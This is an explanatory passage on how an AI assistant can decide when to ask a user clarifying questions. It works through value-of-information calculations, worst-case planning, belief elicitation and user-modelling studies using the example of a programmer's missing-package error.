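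Some questions are useless. If the assistant asked "Shall I reinstall it?", the programmer would say yes under all three belief models. A common way to find a better question is to calculate how much its answer would reduce the assistant's uncertainty on average:

expected information gain = entropy now − average entropy after the answer

Entropy is the measure of uncertainty that AutoToM uses. With base-2 logarithms, which give an answer in bits, it starts here at about 1.16.

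The assistant can use the same formula to choose between tests. Suppose it thinks the programmer's two possible beliefs about the error message are equally likely. Watching her deal with another error on a machine with one environment would provide 0 bits of information, because she would be expected to make the same request under either belief. On a machine with two environments, where the probability that she asks for an installation is 0.9 under one belief and 0.3 under the other, watching her would provide about 0.3 bits.

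But the most informative question isn't always the most useful. Suppose the assistant can ask only one question about the package, and that the programmer will answer truthfully. Asking "Do you think the files are corrupted?" would gain 0.72 bits, while asking "Do you need a fresh copy for some other reason?" would gain only 0.47. But the assistant should switch whichever way she answers the question about corruption. Even if she says no, which raises the chance of a separate reason to 12.5%, switching is still worth 7.5 and reinstalling only 1.25. The other question is better because a yes would lead the assistant to reinstall.

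In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches on ambiguous factual questions. With GPT-5.4-mini, methods that aimed to reduce uncertainty were about as accurate as one that calculated the value of each question, but they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. In a simulated kitchen, the value-based method satisfied 56–59% of a user's preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions as that model. Language models played all the users, so the experiments don't show how much real people would mind being asked.

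The method also asked fewer questions when users could correct a wrong answer. In the package example, suppose the programmer can easily reverse the switch and get her reinstallation, so that a wrong guess is worth 7 instead of −10. Switching is then worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 7 = 9.7, which is better than asking. An assistant shouldn't rely on corrections if its action would delete something she can't recover.

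Sometimes the assistant can find the answer itself. Suppose it checks whether she has installation instructions open in her editor. The probability that she does is 80% if she has a separate reason to reinstall and 5% if she doesn't. If the instructions aren't open, the probability of a separate reason falls to about 2%, and the assistant can switch. If they are open, it rises to 64%, and the assistant should ask. If checking has no downside, this plan has an expected value of about 9.5, and the assistant interrupts her only one time in eight.

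Such checks are more valuable when several agents work for the same person. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) notes that an agent that searches for missing information on one task leaves the person free to help with other tasks. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites earlier studies which found that the effect of an interruption depends on when it comes, and that people need time to recover from a badly timed one. An assistant could therefore save a minor question for a natural break, unless a wrong guess would mean redoing a lot of work.

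### Planning for the worst case

All of this depends on roughly correct probabilities. If the assistant doesn't trust any prior, it can compare each action's worst result across the candidate set. The worst results are −10 for switching, 0 for reinstalling and 9 for asking, so it should still ask.

The two approaches lead to different choices if the programmer is in a meeting and can't answer. Planning for the worst case favours reinstalling, which will probably leave her program broken. The probabilities in the table favour switching by 8 to 1.

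Worst-case planning also depends heavily on which candidates are on the list. Suppose someone adds the possibility that she is recording a demonstration, in which case a question would be worth −20 and reinstalling 0. Under the worst-case rule, the assistant would now reinstall, however unlikely the recording was. Giving the recording a probability of one in a thousand would lower the expected value of asking by only about 0.03.

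Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, notes that decision theorists haven't agreed on a rule for choosing when the best action depends on something unknown. One principle is to avoid an action if another is at least as good in every case and better in some. This would rule out doing nothing, since reinstalling is never worse and helps if she has a separate reason, but it doesn't rule out any of the three actions in the table.

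A range of probabilities is often a better compromise. If the assistant is confident only that the chance of a separate reason is between 2% and 20%, switching is worth between 6 and 9.6. Asking is worth 9, so it could be as much as 3 units better than switching but no more than 0.6 worse. Pure worst-case planning seems most sensible when an action could do severe, permanent harm.

### Assistance games

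The formal setting for these decisions is an assistance game, in which a user and an assistant share a goal but only the user knows what it is. In Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' version, they take turns to send messages or act, and both receive

reward = value of the result to the user − cost of the messages and actions

The assistant benefits from asking a question only if the answer improves the result enough to outweigh the burden of asking. To calculate this, it needs a model of how the user would respond for each thing she might want. With that model, its task becomes a partially observable Markov decision process, like the student's search for lunch, except that the hidden fact is what the user wants.

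In the package example, the assistant must also treat the programmer's beliefs as hidden. If it assumed she knew where the package was, it would take her request as evidence that she had another reason to reinstall it. An assistant that shares her goal can still make this mistake.

### Asking compared with imagining

Instead of asking a question, an assistant could imagine the situation from the user's point of view. *Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) tested whether this helps people understand each other. About two thirds of people surveyed expected it to, but across 24 experiments it did not consistently improve accuracy.

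A final experiment compared imagining a partner's perspective with asking about it. In each of 104 couples, one person predicted, on a seven-point scale, how strongly the other would agree with 20 statements. Before predicting, some spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were that person, and others spent the time asking their partner about all or half of the statements.

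| What people did first | Exactly right, out of 20 | Number they thought were exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| Used any strategy they liked | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Imagined their partner's day | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| Asked about the odd-numbered statements | 6.4 | 13.5 |
| Asked about the even-numbered statements | 7.4 | 14.5 |
| Asked about all the statements | 8.6 | 14.8 |

Asking about all of the statements clearly improved people's accuracy. Imagining did not improve it, and made people significantly less accurate by another measure, the average distance between predictions and answers. Those who asked about half of the statements improved only on that half. People in every group were badly overconfident, and their confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy.

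The test did favour asking, because the correct answers were the partner's own ratings of the same statements. The programmer could easily report that she thinks her package is missing, but she might not think to mention that she assumes pip always uses the environment her program runs in. The result also may not apply to language models, since Ruan and colleagues found that telling models to infer a user's belief improved their solutions. That instruction could help models that had not considered the user's beliefs, whereas Eyal and colleagues' couples had presumably already thought about each other.

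### Stated beliefs as evidence

Economists have traditionally preferred to watch what people choose rather than ask what they believe. Manski argues that they should do both, because they can't separate beliefs from wants by looking at choices alone. He finds it implausible that people's beliefs are correct, as economists often assume. To have correct beliefs, a student deciding whether to go to college would need to know what a degree is worth, which labour economists still argue about.

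His example is the player who makes the offer in the ultimatum game. Many people offer half the money, which looks like fairness but can also be self-interest. Suppose a player has $10 to divide and thinks that an offer of $2 has a 25% chance of being accepted, while an offer of $5 is certain to be accepted. Even if she cares only about her own money, she should offer $5, because she would keep $5 that way and only 0.25 × $8 = $2 on average by offering $2.

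Asking about her beliefs can reveal more. Suppose she says that the chance of acceptance rises steadily from 50% for an offer of nothing to 100% for an offer of $5. A selfish player with those beliefs would offer $2.50, so her offer of $5 suggests that she cares about fairness. If she instead reported the beliefs in the first example, selfish and fair-minded players would both offer $5, so her answer wouldn't show which kind she is.

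Researchers sometimes pay people for accuracy to encourage honest answers. A proper scoring rule is a payment scheme under which a person does best on average by reporting the probability she really believes. In one such scheme, someone who reports a probability of q for an event wins a prize with probability

1 − (1 − q)² if the event happens
1 − q² if it doesn't

If she believes the probability is p, her chance of winning is highest when she reports q = p. For example, if she believes 0.8 and reports it, her chance is 0.8 × 96% + 0.2 × 36% = 84%. If she reports 0.7, it falls to 83%. The rule assumes that the prize is worth the same to her whether or not the event happens, so an observer using it would misjudge the wife's beliefs, just as when relying on her bets, and would still need one of Tsakas's proxies.

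The payments can also make people less honest. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, told students the probability that a red urn had been selected and asked them to report it for a chance to win $8. When students could see how each report would affect their chance of winning, 41.5% of reports were wrong, compared with 21.7% when they were told only that honesty would give them the best chance. Seeing the details tended to pull reports towards 50%. One student explained that reporting 50% gave a 75% chance of winning whichever urn it was. Truthfully reporting a probability of 80% would have given an average chance of 84%, but only 36% if the urn was blue.

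Showing participants the details of their payments can change a study's conclusions. When Danz and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment on competition, men were more overconfident than women when participants didn't see these details, but the difference disappeared when they did. A later review, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2024), concluded that the incentives in the most popular methods of eliciting beliefs discourage honest reports.

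An assistant seldom pays users for answers, but they have other reasons to distort them. The programmer might be embarrassed that she didn't know about the second environment and claim that she did. She may also have no definite probability to report, a problem Manski discussed in a 2017 review. A plain question such as "What do you think has gone wrong?" is probably better than asking for a number.

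That question is also less likely to change the belief it is meant to measure. If the assistant asks "Did you know the package is in another environment?", she learns where it is, and anything she does next reflects her new belief. That may be harmless or even helpful if the aim is to get her program running. But if the assistant wants to know what she believed before, perhaps to interpret her earlier feedback, it should ask the open question first.

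### Explaining instead of asking

An assistant can explain its own view of the situation and let the user correct it, instead of asking what she believes. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to a robot arm mounted on a wheelchair. A user might ask why the arm can't pick up the greenish cup. A language model compares the question with the robot's stored information about objects, what it currently detects, and the actions it can perform. The robot then explains the mismatch, for example by saying that it can't see a green cup.

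The user can accept the explanation or object to it. If the robot says it can't open a drawer because the drawer is already open, she can reply that it is closed, and the robot updates its record. If the robot has missed an object, it can suggest moving the wheelchair for a better view. The robot needs to know only the difference between her beliefs and its record that matters for her request, not everything she believes.

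The programmer's assistant could similarly say, "The package is installed in another environment and its files are intact. I can run your program there, unless you need a fresh copy here." This would correct her if she thought the package was missing or corrupted, and let her object if she wanted a fresh copy for another reason. She would have to read two sentences, but wouldn't have to describe her beliefs.

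The weakness is that the user may be wrong. The robot can take her word that the drawer is closed because she can see it. If the programmer insists that the package isn't on the machine, the assistant should show her the folder and keep its record unchanged.

### Remembering what the user believes

An assistant that remembers its users can avoid asking the same question twice. *ToM-SWE* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) pairs a coding agent with a second agent that models the user. The second agent stores past sessions, summarises what the user wanted in each, and combines the summaries into a profile, which it updates after each task. The coding agent can consult the second agent during a task.

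The researchers tested this on 500 software problems with vague instructions, using simulated users based on real developers' sessions. With the language model Claude Sonnet 4, the pair solved 59.7% of the problems, compared with 18.1% for a coding agent without a user model. The profile's summaries seem to have mattered, because giving a coding agent access to the raw history was less effective. With the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that access lowered the success rate from 18.7% to 14.4%.

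The large gap may come partly from how the simulated users behaved. Some would answer only one question and could refuse to help an agent that asked too many, so an agent that already knew their habits had a big advantage. Real developers may be more patient or explain themselves less clearly.

Seventeen developers then used the system in their own work for three weeks. They accepted 74.1% of its 174 suggestions outright and another 12.1% after changes. This suggests they found the suggestions sensible, but without a control group, it doesn't show that the system helped them work faster or better. Many suggestions also concerned preferences, such as keeping edits small, which are easier to learn from past sessions than what a developer currently believes about a bug.

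Stored beliefs about a user can go out of date. *TARS* (Todisco, Della Porta and colleagues, 2026), a tool that explains code, asks developers about their expertise, role and preferences, then uses the answers as a fixed profile for every explanation. Someone who called herself a beginner in January could still be getting beginner's explanations in June unless she filled in the questionnaire again. In a test with 18 people, those using the tool finished 26% faster on average, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and they understood the code about equally well without it.

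An outdated belief could do more harm than an outdated preference. Suppose the assistant records that the programmer thinks a ModuleNotFoundError means the package is nowhere on the machine. After the assistant explains environments to her, she may deliberately ask for a second copy of the package. If the assistant relies on the old record, it will instead move her program to the environment that already has the package and explain environments to her again.

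The assistant should therefore become less confident in the record as the programmer has chances to learn. If it was 90% sure that she held the belief, and each later error gives her a 30% chance of discovering the truth, its confidence after four errors should be 0.9 × 0.7⁴, or about 22%. It should also store the evidence and date with each record, so that it can distinguish an old inference from something she said this morning. Zhou and colleagues recommend that users know what the system stores and can delete it, which would let the programmer remove the entry about her as soon as it stopped being true.
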